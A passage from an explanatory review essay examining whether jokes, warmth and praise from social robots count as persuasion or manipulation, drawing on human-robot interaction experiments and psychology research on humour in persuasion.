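# Jokes, Warmth and Approval from Social Robots: Persuasion or Manipulation?

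## What are social robots, social rewards and manipulation?

A social robot is a robot designed to interact with people through speech, gaze, gesture and displayed emotion. Designers can make such a robot joke, praise and show affection, and experimenters have tested whether this changes what people choose. Hashemian, Paiva and colleagues (2019), in *Social Power in Human-Robot Interaction*, seated people one at a time at a table with two robots, each promoting its own box of coffee capsules. One robot listed the qualities of its coffee, while the other told jokes. A joke gives the visitor no information about the coffee, so if it affects the choice, it does so by some means other than argument. The choice of coffee matters little, but the same kind of influence could matter much more when robots remind people to exercise, keep them company in old age or greet them in shops. Philosophers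 disagree about when such influence amounts to manipulation.

### Social robots

Researchers have no agreed definition of a social robot. *What Makes a Robot Social?* (Henschel, Laban and Cross, 2021) reports that the definitions in use share a few traits: the robot has a physical body and at least some autonomy, and it interacts with people in ways that observers see as social. Users in one long home study that the paper reviews wanted more than this. They cared most about two-way interaction, kept comparing the robot with their friends, and were disappointed when it could not respond as a friend would. Requiring a body excludes chatbots and voice assistants such as Alexa, although much of the research on them is also relevant to robots.

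Several kinds of social robot are already in use. Paro, a cuddly robot shaped like a baby harp seal, keeps older people and people with cognitive impairments company in care settings. Pepper, a humanoid from SoftBank Robotics, has been used in shops. In April 2020, one stood at the checkout of a German supermarket and reminded customers of the pandemic hygiene rules. MiRo, which looks like a cross between a puppy and a rabbit, is an educational toy for children. Jibo, a family robot introduced in 2014, is the standard example of how a home robot can fail commercially. The company sold its assets in 2018 and told owners the following year that it would shut down the servers.

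Jibo was an early companion robot, a type of social robot designed for a lasting relationship with its user, usually at home or in care. Companies are trying again. *The AI experts behind this adorable robot* (Banino, 2026) describes the Familiar, a furry prototype whose personality develops as its relationship with its owner deepens. The former head of the vacuum-cleaner maker iRobot unveiled it in May 2026. *UBTech Launches U1 Humanoid Robot for Companionship in China* (Jungco, 2026) reports that the robot maker UBTech has launched lifelike humanoids in China for emotional support at home. Other home robots have more practical jobs. *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (Associated Press, 2026) describes Robbie, a robot that lives with a couple in New Hampshire, rolls into their living room several times a day and asks whether they want to exercise.

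### Social rewards and social power

A social reward is something pleasant that one party gives another through interaction, such as a joke, praise or attention. Hashemian and colleagues point out that social rewards are practical for robot designers because, unlike money or free samples, they never run out.

Social rewards can be conditional or unconditional. A person receives a conditional reward only if they make the choice the giver wants, as when a robot offers to tell a visitor a joke if they take the box of coffee it recommends. The joke adds to the value of that box, and the visitor can weigh it as they would a free mug. An unconditional reward comes whatever the person chooses, as when the robot tells the joke first and the visitor can still take the other box. Because this leaves the options unchanged, it must influence the choice in another way if it does so at all, perhaps by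 improving the visitor's mood, making them like the robot or making them feel they owe it something. Hashemian and colleagues' 2019 summary does not specify which kind of reward their robot's jokes were.

Praise can be hard to classify as persuasion or manipulation. For example, a kitchen robot might say "good choice" whenever its owner picks the salad and say nothing when the owner picks the pizza. Its praise depends on the choice, but the robot never says so, and the owner may learn to pick the salad without noticing the pattern.

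Much of the robot research on rewards borrows from an older theory of social power, which is the ability to get someone to do what they would not otherwise do. The psychologists John French and Bertram Raven proposed in 1959 that this ability has five bases:

- Reward power comes from being able to give the other person something they want. The joking robot has a little of it.
- Coercive power comes from being able to punish. A companion robot that went silent for the evening whenever its owner skipped a walk would be using it.
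- Legitimate power comes from a role that other people accept as carrying the right to give instructions. The Pepper at the checkout could draw on the supermarket's right to set rules for its customers.
- Expert power comes from knowledge, or from a reputation for it. The second coffee robot relied on this when it recited facts.
- Referent power comes from liking, admiration or a wish to be close to someone. *Designing Persuasive Social Robots for Health Behavior Change* (2026), a review of robots that encourage healthier habits, counts nine studies in which the robot tried to form a bond with the user. In five studies it called people by name.

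Two of these kinds of power are hard to apply to robots. In *Persuasive Social Robots using Social Power Dynamics*, Hashemian (2019) doubted that people in a laboratory would believe a robot had authority over them, and asked what could give a robot the right to punish anyone. The Lisbon group still went on to try coercive power, and *Building Persuasive Robots with Social Power Strategies* (Hashemian, Couto and colleagues, 2023) reports three studies with robots that drew on expert, reward and coercive power.

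The bases of power also overlap. A robot that jokes rewards its listener and probably becomes more likeable, which gives it referent power. Someone who takes the joking robot's coffee may want more jokes or may simply have come to like the robot, and we can't tell which from the choice alone.

### Do people treat machines as social partners?

All of this depends on a joke from a machine working as a reward. The classic evidence comes from "computers are social actors" research, which began in the 1990s and holds that people automatically apply social rules to machines. In the best-known experiment, Reeves and Nass (1996) tested whether people are polite to computers. People judge someone's performance more kindly when that person asks than when a third party does, and Reeves and Nass reported that they extend the same courtesy to computers.

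In that experiment, a desktop computer presented each participant with 20 facts about American culture, set a 12-question test, and then praised its own teaching. Participants then rated the computer, some on the same machine and others on an identical machine in another room. Those who used the same machine gave it an average of 5.6 on an index out of ten, while the others gave it 4.5. Reeves and Nass attributed the gap to evolution. They argued that human brains developed in a world where only living things behaved socially, so social cues set off social reactions whatever their source. Such a reaction is different from anthropomorphism, which is attributing human feelings, intentions or character to something that is not human. On their account, a person can be polite to a computer while firmly denying that it has feelings.

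Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the procedure with 132 people, compared with about 20 in the original comparison, and did not find the same difference. Both groups rated the computer 5.7. Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially to a technology only while it is new, but acknowledges that people today may instead assume that two computers share their data, in which case they could have been polite to both.

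This replication is a good reason to reject the claim that everyone responds socially to every machine, but it is weaker evidence against social responses to social robots. The experimenters deliberately gave the computer no face or voice, and it never called itself "I", whereas a social robot usually has some or all of these features. *The Artificial Personality Model*, a 2026 work on conversational programs, also treats the core idea as still valid, with desktop computers as a possible exception. The worry about novelty does apply to robots, though. Heyselaar cites robot tutors whose advantage over ordinary teaching shrank after three weeks, and Henschel and colleagues recount that one owner told researchers visitors quickly lost interest in Pepper. Results from a single laboratory session may therefore be a poor guide to how people respond to a robot they have had at home for a year.

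*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 162 studies in which people dealt either with another person or with a chatbot, virtual character or robot that did the same job equally well. People relied on the machines, confided in them and adapted to them about as much as they did with humans. They also reported similar enjoyment, although the statistical support for that similarity was weaker. But they shared less with machines, felt less guilt towards them, and attributed less intention and responsibility to them. The review did not look at jokes in particular. If the pattern holds for jokes, a robot's joke might please people nearly as much as a person's while leaving them feeling less indebted.

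Knowing that a robot is a machine may not protect people much from its influence. Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Isn't Power*, observe that people read feelings into the movements of abstract shapes and grow attached to film characters they know are fictional. A robot that holds someone's gaze seems to be paying attention when its software is only tracking a face, and Berzuk and colleagues doubt that explaining this to users would cancel the effect. They cite a robot that got people to help it for nearly 30% longer by following a script fitted to their cultural background. Having a physical body also seems to make a robot more persuasive. Franklin and Ashton (2022), in *Preference Change in Persuasive Robotics*, cite an experiment in which people complied more with instructions from a robot than from a tablet computer.

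### Reactance

People also feel reactance, an urge to resist influence when they sense that their freedom to choose is under pressure. Fransen, Smit and Verlegh (2015), in *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, describe it as a mixture of anger and silent counter-argument, and note that it can arise even when the advice is in the person's own interest. Sometimes it produces a "boomerang effect", in which people do less of what the message urged. Reactance can arise even without an order or an explicit threat. *When Visual Communication Backfires*, a study of appeals to Swiss residents to cut their carbon emissions, treats the attempt to persuade as itself a threat to freedom.

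This gives a designer a reason to have Robbie ask about exercise rather than give an instruction, and to use jokes if they make the pressure less noticeable. Fransen and colleagues report that people argue less against stories than against open appeals because a story's persuasive purpose is harder to see, and that the arguing may return once something exposes that purpose. Whether jokes work the same way here would have to be tested. If they do, they persuade partly because the listener doesn't think about what they are for, which is one of the things that make people suspect manipulation.

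### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

Ethicists usually start by distinguishing roughly between rational persuasion, coercion and manipulation. Rational persuasion offers reasons. A Pepper robot running on a language model did this in *Exploring persuasive interactions with generative social robots* (2025), when it suggested that a participant give more of a donation to a health charity and argued that health crises were urgent and global. Coercion uses threats or force to leave someone no acceptable alternative, for example if a robot blocked the door until a visitor took its coffee. Manipulation is influence that is neither of these and that people usually think wrongs its target. Its exact definition is disputed. In *An Elusive Concept*, Cohen (2025) places it alongside persuasion, coercion and deception, and holds that philosophy still lacks a broad theory of it.

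The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) opens with ten tactics that one could reasonably call manipulative. The first is charming someone into wanting to please you, which is close to what a joking sales robot does. Another is making it clear that you will sulk or withdraw your friendship if you do not get your way, which fits the companion robot that goes silent after a missed walk. Its silence would count as coercive power in French and Raven's scheme, but few ethicists would call it coercion, since the owner can tolerate the silence.

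However, influence that relies on neither reasons nor threats is not necessarily manipulation. People dress up for job interviews to make an impression, and hardly anyone objects, even though their clothes are little indication of what they will be like at work. So a robot that uses a joke to sell coffee is not necessarily manipulating the customer, even if the joke works and is no reason to buy coffee. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in politics*, classes persuasion, manipulation, coercion and physical force as forms of power, so experimental evidence that a robot has social power does not by itself establish which of them it used.

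Psychologists use "persuasion" for any deliberate attempt to change attitudes or behaviour without force. Fransen and colleagues' examples include a doctor encouraging patients to take their medicine and a television commercial that plays on parents' love for their families. In ethics, the word often covers only influence that offers reasons. A psychologist who calls a robot "persuasive" therefore means that it changes minds or behaviour, which doesn't rule out manipulation. Some writers on robot design blur the terms the other way, by treating persuasion as a form of manipulation. The HRI Value Compass' *Autonomy*, a guide to values in human-robot interaction, lists both persuasion and nudging under the heading of manipulation.

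Do jokes, warmth and approval from a robot change what people choose, and if so, is it wrong to influence them that way? Experiments can answer the first question, but they can't answer the second on their own, because a joke may be an attempt at manipulation even if it fails, and one that sways everybody may be harmless.

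## How do jokes influence decisions between people?

Psychologists tested whether a joke affects the price in a negotiation decades before anyone tried it with a robot. In an experiment by O'Quin and Aronoff (1981), recounted in the textbook chapter *Practical Humor*, participants negotiated to buy a painting from someone secretly working for the experimenters. Buyers who heard an offer with a joke about throwing in a pet frog paid more than buyers who heard no joke.

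Some everyday explanations don't fit this result. The buyers presumably didn't expect to get a frog, so they weren't paying for an extra. The joke was a reward they got whether or not they agreed to the price, and it neither threatened them nor told them anything about the painting. *Practical Humor* suggests that the joke made the remaining price gap look too small to fight over, which let both sides settle without losing face. That may well explain why the frog joke worked, but not why an unrelated joke at the start of the haggling might help.

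Jokes can also help buyers. Garnier, Hamstra and colleagues (2024), in *A little humor goes a long way?*, asked 589 people to imagine selling a wardrobe on an online marketplace. When the buyer's offer included a joke, 82% accepted it, compared with 62% when it did not. The joke made the buyer seem friendlier. The researchers had thought it might seem impertinent, but it did not. Because the sale was imaginary, participants lost no money by accepting a low offer.

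A joke can help the person who tells it without hurting the other side. Kurtzberg, Naquin and Belkin (2009) had business students negotiate by e-mail, and pairs who began with something funny trusted each other more and were more satisfied with the deal. The person who sent the joke did better, but the two sides also gained more in total because they found more of the points on which their interests already matched.

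### How large is the effect?

Walter, Cody and colleagues (2018), in *A Priest, a Rabbi, and a Minister Walk into a Bar*, combined 89 studies of humour and persuasion from several fields. They found an average correlation of .13 between the two, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If 100 people got a message with jokes, 100 got it without, and half of the 200 were persuaded, a correlation of .13 would mean about 13 more people were persuaded in the group that got the jokes, or roughly 56 against 43.

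By the same conversion, the gap is about 23 people per hundred for what the audience learned, 12 for their attitudes and 9 for what they intended to do. The 20-point gap in the wardrobe experiment is therefore well above average. If intentions carried over into purchases, 9 extra customers per hundred would matter a lot to a supermarket chain, though individual shoppers would probably not notice the influence.

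In advertising, too, humour affects enjoyment more than choice. It improves people's opinion of an advertisement about twice as much as it improves their opinion of the brand. It also raises their intention to buy, but someone can enjoy a commercial without wanting the product.

Walter and colleagues found that persuasion rose with the intensity of the humour up to a point and then fell. In studies of advertising alone, however, brands did better the funnier people found the advertisement. Walter and colleagues covered more fields, so their result is probably the safer guide outside advertising. They also found that when people care about the subject, jokes work better if they relate to the message.

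### Why might a joke work?

Psychologists have proposed several mechanisms, and each makes a different prediction about when a joke should work.

| Mechanism | What the joke does | What we should see if this is right |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | It makes the listener warm to the joker. | The joke fails if the listener does not come to like the joker. |
| Returning a favour | It makes the listener feel that they owe the joker something. | The listener gives way to the joker, but not to somebody else who asks. |
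| Good mood | It cheers the listener up. | Any source of cheer works, and it helps whoever asks next. |
| Distraction | It takes up the attention the listener needs for counterarguments. | Any equally absorbing interruption works, even a dull one. |
| Lowered resistance | It keeps the listener's wariness from turning into dislike. | The joke helps most with people who are on their guard. |

These can operate together, and distraction may be the way in which a joke lowers resistance.

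People tend to say yes to those they like. *The Science and Practice of Persuasion* (Cialdini and Goldstein, 2002) gives the example of Tupperware parties, where people sell plastic kitchenware to friends in their own homes. Guests' liking for the hostess influenced their purchases twice as much as their opinion of the products did. Humour can produce liking quickly. Strangers who do something funny together feel closer afterwards than strangers who do something just as enjoyable but not funny.

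In the wardrobe experiment, the buyer's apparent friendliness seemed to explain why the joke worked. *Sticks and Stones* (Bitterly, Yip and Schweitzer, 2016) reports something similar even for aggressive jokes. Across three experiments, such jokes could help the joker in a negotiation, and a feeling of closeness explained the link. Jokes that were too offensive harmed the joker's results. In advertising, however, there is no evidence that humour makes people like the advertiser more. Liking may matter more when the joker is in the room, since an audience doesn't meet the company behind an advert.

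**Returning a favour.** *Techniques of Social Influence* (Dolinski, 2016) lists reciprocation as one of Robert Cialdini's six principles of social influence. A buyer who laughs at a seller's joke might feel obliged to give something in return. This would fit what O'Quin and Aronoff found, but so would liking the seller, and none of these bargaining experiments separates the two explanations. Feeling obliged also can't explain cases where nobody in particular has told the joke. In one experiment, readers of a made-up online magazine preferred energy drinks, pens and scissors shown beside funny cartoons to similar products shown beside bland drawings.

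Joseph Forgas (1998) tested how mood affects people's responses to requests in a university library. Dolinski recounts that Forgas left envelopes on the desks, some containing funny cartoons and others pictures of car accidents. After a reader had looked through one, a stranger asked for some paper, either politely or almost rudely. Readers who had seen the cartoons were more likely to hand it over, but mainly when the request was rude. Mood made practically no difference when the request was polite.

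Forgas argues that people respond to ordinary polite requests almost automatically, but that a rude request makes them stop and judge it, and a good mood makes that judgement kinder. The cartoons came from an envelope, not from the person who wanted the paper, so liking that person or feeling indebted to them does not explain the result. The first experiment could not show whether the cartoons made readers more generous or the accidents made them less so, but the pattern was the same in a second experiment that also had a group reading neutral texts about the library.

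A good mood can also make people less willing to help. Isen and Simmonds (1978) asked people to read passages from a book. Those in a good mood were especially willing if told that the passages would cheer them up, but very rarely agreed if told that the passages were sad. It seems they wanted to protect their mood. A joke may therefore be a poor way to introduce a request to do something unpleasant.

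Mood also affects how people weigh arguments. In Petty and Cacioppo's Elaboration Likelihood Model (1986), people can be persuaded by examining the arguments (the central route) or by cues such as the speaker's qualifications or charm (the peripheral route). Mackie and Worth (1989) showed participants either a comedy sketch or a documentary, then gave them about a minute to read a message opposing their view on gun control. The arguments were either strong or weak, and the supposed speaker was either a legal scholar or a first-year student.

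Participants who had watched the documentary responded to the strength of the arguments, whoever made them, while those who had watched the comedy responded to the scholar's prestige, even when the arguments were weak. Mackie and Worth got comparable results when they cheered people up with a small lottery win, so the effect isn't specific to jokes. The effect disappeared when participants could read for as long as they liked. A joke is therefore more likely to help a bad argument if the listener has to decide quickly.

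### Distraction and resistance

A joke is pleasant, but understanding it takes some attention. Strick, Holland and colleagues (2012), in *Those who laugh are defenseless*, separated these two features in experiments on advertising. They first showed that people who are on guard against an advertiser form negative associations with the brand. They then tested whether humour prevents this and, if so, whether the pleasure or the distraction is responsible.

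Jarrett (2012), in *Humour reduces our resistance to aggressive marketing*, describes the procedure. The researchers showed 86 Dutch students pictures of 12 foreign peppermint brands, each with one of four kinds of text:

- A funny text was both pleasant and distracting.
- A positive but unfunny text was pleasant without being distracting.
- A simple maths problem was distracting without being especially pleasant.
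- A plain neutral text was neither.

To make half of the students wary, the researchers told them beforehand that a cunning supermarket manager was involved in the study, planned to bombard students with advertisements, and was even willing to use subliminal messages.

Three minutes after the students saw the brands, the researchers indirectly measured their associations with them. They flashed a brand on a screen just before a positive or negative word, and the student had to categorise the word as quickly as possible. If someone has good associations with a brand, seeing it should speed up their response to a positive word.

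The wary students had more negative associations with the brands, except where the accompanying text had distracted them. A maths problem prevented these associations as well as a joke did. Pleasant texts, funny or not, gave the brands positive associations, whether or not the student was wary. A joke therefore both prevented negative associations and created positive ones.

Another experiment tested whether this affected what people wanted. Students saw energy drinks with pictures instead of texts, then said how many discount coupons they would like for each brand. They generally preferred the drinks shown with pleasant pictures. Wary students also favoured drinks shown with distracting pictures, including neutral ones. The more resistance a student reported, the more they tended to favour the brands with funny pictures.

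This is good evidence that a joke can weaken someone's resistance to persuasion without giving them a reason to drop it. The joke could affect students even if they didn't remember that it had come with the brand. However, the distraction also made students worse at remembering the brands that came with funny material, which is a drawback for the advertiser. The results may not apply to purchases that buyers care about more than coupons for an unfamiliar drink, or to conversations with a salesperson, since these students were only looking at pictures.

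Some sales techniques distract people without humour. In the "disrupt-then-reframe" technique, which Dolinski describes, the seller says something slightly odd, such as giving a price in cents instead of dollars, then immediately offers a reason to buy. The technique has worked in sales and in collecting petition signatures. The pet frog joke may have helped similarly by interrupting a buyer who was preparing a counter-offer.

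### When people discount a joke

Joking can also make people take a message less seriously. Nabi, Moyer-Gusé and Byrne (2007) ran two studies, with 212 and 204 students, on political jokes by the comedians Bill Maher and Chris Rock. Some students read the originals and others read versions rewritten to be less funny. The funnier versions made students like the comedian more and mentally argue less with the message, but students also discounted the message as just a joke. The two effects roughly cancelled out, and the humour made no significant difference to attitudes immediately afterwards.

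The humour did make a difference a week later. Psychologists call this a sleeper effect, in which people forget why they dismissed an argument but remember the argument itself. If it were common, most studies would underestimate humour's effect, because they measure attitudes immediately. But Walter and colleagues looked for a sleeper effect across their studies and did not find it, so this one result is weak evidence that jokes have a delayed effect.

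Jokes may also make the statements around them less believable. *The impression management benefits of humorous self-disclosures* reports that people are less likely to believe someone who admits to being bad at maths if the person adds "Geometry is where I draw the line." The proposed explanation is that listeners think the speaker is now trying to entertain them rather than inform them. Advertising research also finds that humour makes the source less credible. A seller who jokes between two facts about the coffee may therefore make both facts less convincing. The pet frog joke didn't carry this risk because it wasn't meant to support a factual claim.

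### Which audiences does humour fail with?

Nicholas Carcioppolo, a communication researcher at the University of Miami, has studied which people respond to humorous messages. *Understanding the many uses of humor* (Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Carcioppolo's team divided audiences by whether they favoured the behaviour a message recommended, and whether this attitude came from their values. Participants then saw social media advertisements, some funny. One mocking advertisement for an invented coffee brand read, "There is no such thing as strong coffee. Just Weak People." Another, for flu vaccination, made fun of the belief that vaccines contain microchips.

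People whose values opposed the behaviour found the messages least funny, and the team concluded that humour is a poor way to change what they do. They may feel that a joke stigmatises them, especially if it mocks people who disagree. Those who already supported the behaviour because of their values found the messages funniest, but they may not have needed persuading. People who found an advertisement funny also had better attitudes and intentions, but this is weak evidence that the humour changed their minds, since people who agree with a joke's point are more likely to laugh at it. The team advises aiming at the people in between, whose attitudes don't rest on their values.

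Strick and colleagues did find that jokes work on wary people, but the students in their study distrusted a marketing campaign, had no deep objection to peppermints, and were not the subject of the jokes. Someone who refuses a vaccine on principle and then reads a joke about people who refuse vaccines is in a very different position. Distraction can keep a new dislike from forming, but there is little reason to expect it to remove a conviction someone already holds.

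*Health Message Outcomes of Humor Appeals* (2026), a systematic review, advises against humour in health campaigns for some audiences, such as young people and parents, and for illnesses that are severe or affect vulnerable groups. The review found humour particularly useful for easing distress and for reaching people who lack the motivation or ability to think about a health message. For example, Conway and Dubé (2002) found that funny messages about sunscreen and condoms worked better than serious ones on people who described themselves as forceful and dominant, who tend to avoid distressing thoughts. The humour made no difference for other people.

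### Which explanations have direct support?

Distraction and pleasant associations have the most direct support, because Strick and colleagues varied each separately and each affected what people preferred. Their experiments also support the idea that humor lowers resistance, at least for unfamiliar brands. Mood has experimental support too, but its effect depends on what someone is asking for and how long the listener has to think.

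The evidence for liking is less direct. The negotiation researchers measured how friendly or close the joker seemed and found that this statistically accounted for the result, as we would expect if liking caused it. But a joke changes several things at once, and something that changes along with liking could be the cause instead. Strick and colleagues avoided this difficulty by using maths problems, but nobody has found an equally neat way to let a listener hear a joke without coming to like the joker more.

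The idea that people feel they owe something for a joke is still conjecture, and so is the suggestion that the frog helped both sides to save face. An experimenter could test the first idea by having the listener do the joker a small favour before the bargaining starts. The favour should cancel any debt but leave the listener's liking for the joker in place, so if the joke still raised the price, debt would be an unlikely explanation.

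## Do a robot's jokes change what people choose?

Researchers have run far fewer experiments on jokes from robots than on jokes between people, and many of the robot experiments asked for opinions instead of observing a choice. In three of the robot experiments, people heard a robot tell jokes and then made a real or hypothetical choice. None of the three clearly shows that the jokes changed the choice.

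### The coffee experiment

The Lisbon coffee experiment comes closest to a real sales pitch. Hashemian and colleagues recruited 51 people and used two Emys robots, each with a face, blinking eyes and a moving head. The robots looked the same but had different names and voices. The researchers called the one that told jokes the Joker and the one that recited facts the Expert. They swapped the roles for half of the sessions in case some participants preferred one voice.

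Three identical boxes of coffee capsules stood on the table, and nobody could see inside them. Each robot had a box labelled with its name in front of it, and an unlabelled box stood between them. Participants listened to both robots without knowing the purpose of the experiment, then picked a box. Afterwards they rated each robot's warmth, competence and persuasiveness, and how uncomfortable it made them. They also said which robot they would rather deal with and how likely they were to follow its suggestions in future.

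Participants saw the two robots differently in warmth and competence, but the robots were about equally persuasive. Hashemian and colleagues concluded that jokes and facts are equally viable ways for a robot to persuade people. In their 2023 overview, they add that people with different personalities preferred robots that drew on different kinds of power. Jokes could therefore sway some people and put others off, even if the two robots are about equally persuasive on average, although someone who prefers a robot may not choose its coffee.

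### Did the robots persuade anyone?

The claim that both robots persuaded people depends on how many chose the middle box. Hashemian and colleagues assumed that without persuasion people would choose at random, so about 17 of the 51 would take each of the three boxes. On that assumption, if far fewer took the middle box, the robots must have drawn people away from it. But the experiment had no group that chose while the robots stayed silent, so the even split is a guess.

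It may well be a bad guess, because the middle box, unlike the others, had no name on it and no robot recommending it. People who can't see inside the boxes may prefer one that somebody has recommended, however poor the recommendation. They may also have assumed that the task was to choose between the two robots. In either case, people would have avoided the middle box even if the jokes had no effect.

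To isolate the effect of the jokes, the researchers would have needed a robot that recommended its coffee without joking or giving facts. Hashemian considered adding a robot with no source of social power as a control, but worried that it would seem inactive and make a bad impression. Any ordinary robot might then look persuasive by comparison.

The finding that the robots were equally persuasive has a different weakness. It means that the researchers found no reliable difference between them, and with only 51 people, a difference has to be large to be reliable. If everyone took one of the two recommended boxes and the robots really were equally persuasive, each choice would be like a coin toss. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that extreme less than 5% of the time.

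A split of 32 to 19 would not meet this standard, since coin tosses produce a split at least that uneven about 9% of the time. A split of 33 to 18 would just meet it, at 4.9%, so one robot would have needed nearly twice as many takers as the other. If six people had taken the middle box, the remaining 45 would have had to split 30 to 15.

A much smaller difference could matter to a business. If 60% of customers chose the joking robot's coffee, it would outsell its rival by 50%. But an experiment with 51 people would detect that preference only about three times in ten. So the result leaves open that jokes may work somewhat better than facts, somewhat worse or equally well. Hashemian acknowledged that the study could not establish which robot was more persuasive, or why.

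### Choosing a worse option

In the Lisbon group's next study, the robot had a harder task: persuading people to take the less desirable option. *Persuasive Social Robots using Reward/Coercion Strategies* (2020) reports that 90 participants made a real choice and that, according to preliminary results, the robot succeeded. Hashemian, Couto and colleagues (2020) describe what appears to be the same experiment in *Investigating Reward/Punishment Strategies in the Persuasiveness of Social Robots*. The robot rewarded some participants and punished others, and the researchers compared both groups with a control condition.

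This is a better test than the coffee experiment. The control condition shows what people would have chosen otherwise, and people rarely pick a worse option by accident. The test is also closer to what worries critics of persuasive robots, because participants who went along with the robot gave up a better option. In the coffee experiment, nobody could tell which box was best, so participants lost nothing that they knew of by following the robot's advice.

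Neither summary of the experiment describes the reward as a joke, so the experiment is better evidence about rewards in general than about humour. If participants received the reward only for choosing the worse option, some may have sensibly decided that the worse option plus the reward was the better deal.

Participants found the punishing robot about as warm as the rewarding one, and no more uncomfortable to deal with. That is surprising if people resent punishment. Perhaps the punishment was too mild to bother anyone, or the groups were too small to reveal a difference.

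A third study, described in Hashemian and colleagues' 2023 overview, found that the effect of power on persuasion did not fade over time and might even grow in some circumstances. This is some evidence against the idea that people respond to robots only while the robots are new to them. Jokes may still wear out faster than other rewards, since most are less funny the second time. The study also found that using more power did not necessarily persuade people more.

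### Jokes before a card game

Sienkiewicz and Indurkhya (2023), in *Is a humorous robot more trustworthy?*, compared jokes with small talk. Forty people in Krakow each met a Nao, a 58-centimetre humanoid robot. It told half of them two jokes and talked to the others about the weather. The jokes were Polish puns. In one, the robot asked what a flying cat is called, and the answer was "kotlecik", a small cutlet, which sounds like the words for "cat" and "flies" run together. A hidden operator controlled what the robot said, but the researchers told participants that it was autonomous.

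The experimenter then showed the participant three cards, one of them red, shuffled them behind her back and laid them face down. The participant guessed which card was red, and the robot suggested a different one. If the participant asked why, the robot said its suggestion was based on intuition. The robot had no more information than the participant, so there was no good reason to take its advice.

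Thirteen of the 20 people who had heard the jokes followed the robot, compared with 16 of the 20 who had not. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about 29% of the time, so this is not good evidence that jokes backfire. The 16 also seem to include two people who switched to the third card, which the robot had not suggested. Excluding them would leave 14 followers in the group without jokes, compared with 13 in the group with jokes.

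The experiment is not good evidence that jokes are useless, either. So many people followed the robot that talked about the weather that jokes could add little. By Sienkiewicz and Indurkhya's statistical test, all 20 people in the joke group would have had to follow the robot for the difference from the weather group's 16 to be significant. Following the robot also didn't lower anyone's chance of being right, since each card was equally likely to be red. People who follow a robot when guessing blindly might not do so when deciding about money.

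Talking about the weather is also friendly. Hashemian reports that in earlier experiments, small talk affected how much people trusted an Emys robot and how much money they donated after meeting a Nao robot. The Krakow experiment therefore compared two sociable robots, and a robot that went straight to the cards might have done worse than both.

Participants also filled in a questionnaire about how much they trusted the robot. The joking robot scored slightly higher, averaging 5.34 out of 7 against 5.12, but the difference was not significant. People who had followed the robot's advice also did not rate it as significantly more trustworthy than those who had ignored it. People's opinions of a robot may therefore not predict what they do, which is a reason to be careful with studies that measure only opinions.

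### An imagined choice of drink

*The Effectiveness of Robot-Enacted Messages* (2022) describes an experiment with 206 students in Sydney. They imagined standing at a vending machine on a hot afternoon and chose between two invented energy drinks, one high in caffeine and the other in sugar. A Nao robot then tried to talk them into switching. It either made them feel guilty about the harm their choice could do, told a joke or gave plain facts. When it joked, it giggled and put its hands over its mouth.

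About a quarter of the students who heard the guilt message switched their choice. The three messages did not differ significantly in how many people they persuaded, and chance would produce differences at least that large more than half the time. The researchers describe guilt as more likely to change people's choices, but their test does not support this.

Students rated the joking robot as less manipulative than the guilt-inducing one, with averages of 5.05 and 4.67 on a seven-point scale where higher scores meant less manipulative. They also reported a stronger intention to buy after a joke (4.48) than after a guilt message (3.72). But the joke was not significantly better than plain facts on any measure. The experiment therefore gives designers who want to avoid seeming manipulative good reason to avoid guilt, but no strong reason to replace facts with jokes.

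The students may also have been unusually alert to persuasion, because the experiment was connected to a coursework report in which they had to analyse whether the message was effective and what kind of appeal it used. A customer at a real machine would probably pay less attention to the robot's technique. The choice was also imaginary, so nobody had to give up a drink they wanted.

### Can a funny robot stop people jumping the queue?

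The most favourable result for robot humour comes from *Predicting humor effectiveness of robots for human line cutting* (Ushijima, Satake and Kanda, 2024), which aimed to help a security robot persuade queue-jumpers to go to the back of the queue. The researchers paid 100 professional writers in Japan for 500 funny lines the robot could say. Online raters imagined jumping the queue in various simulated scenes, and judged how well each line would work on them and how uncomfortable it would make them. The researchers used these ratings to train a program that picks a suitable line for a particular queue-jumper, such as a man with a young boy.

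In a test of the program, 350 people watched a video in which an actor of their own age and gender pushed into a queue at an exhibition. They imagined being the actor and watched a robot tell them off, once with a funny line and once with an ordinary one. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated how likely each line was to discourage them. The funny lines averaged 5.27 and the ordinary ones 4.65.

The difference is clear, but humour may not be the cause. The program chose each funny line from the five it predicted would work best on that kind of queue-jumper, while the ordinary lines were the ones the writers had suggested most often. Serious lines chosen in the same way as the funny ones might have worked equally well.

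Some of the lines are more than jokes. One appeals to shame or responsibility by asking the queue-jumper to set a good example because children are watching. Ushijima and colleagues also give an example they consider effective with children, in which the robot warns that the police might take their parents away. A child who believed this would feel threatened, although an adult would take it as a joke.

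We also don't know whether the participants would really have left the queue. Telling a researcher that you would obey a robot is easier than losing your place in a line. Ushijima and colleagues cite an experiment in which about half of 160 people did not comply when a robot asked them to stop using their phones while walking. A real test would be slow, because the researchers saw fewer than one queue-jumper a day when they had a robot manage a queue at an event.

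The study is more informative about which jokes fail. Raters disliked a line in which the robot apologised that the customers "are not sorted by how soon they will die". The program predicted a line's effectiveness better when it took discomfort into account, although a few lines scored high on both.

Even so, the program was not very good at predicting which lines would work. Its average squared error was only 13% lower than if it had predicted the average score for every line. It used an early OpenAI text model, and its only information about the people in the queue was their appearance, so a robot with a newer model and more information about its listener might do much better.

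Babel, Kraus and Baumann (2021), in *Development and Testing of Psychological Conflict Resolution Strategies for Assertive Robots*, studied a more everyday conflict: a cleaning robot needs someone to move out of its way. They tested 15 strategies, including humour, in two online experiments with 61 and 93 people. Positive and neutral strategies were more acceptable and more effective than negative ones, and some negative ones, such as threats and commands, provoked fear and reactance. A joke is therefore probably safer than an order, but this comparison between groups of strategies does not show that a joke works better than a polite request.

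### Which jokes do people accept from a robot?

A joke can hardly work as a reward if the listener doesn't find it funny. Velentza and Bosser (2026), in *Humor Style Drives Laughter, Topic Shapes Acceptability*, had a humanoid robot called Navel tell eight jokes to 16 students at a French engineering school. The language model GPT-4 had written the jokes, and the researchers had picked out the best examples of four styles:

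- Affiliative jokes try to bring people together.
- Self-enhancing jokes take a cheerful view of the joker's own troubles.
- Aggressive jokes tease or mock somebody else.
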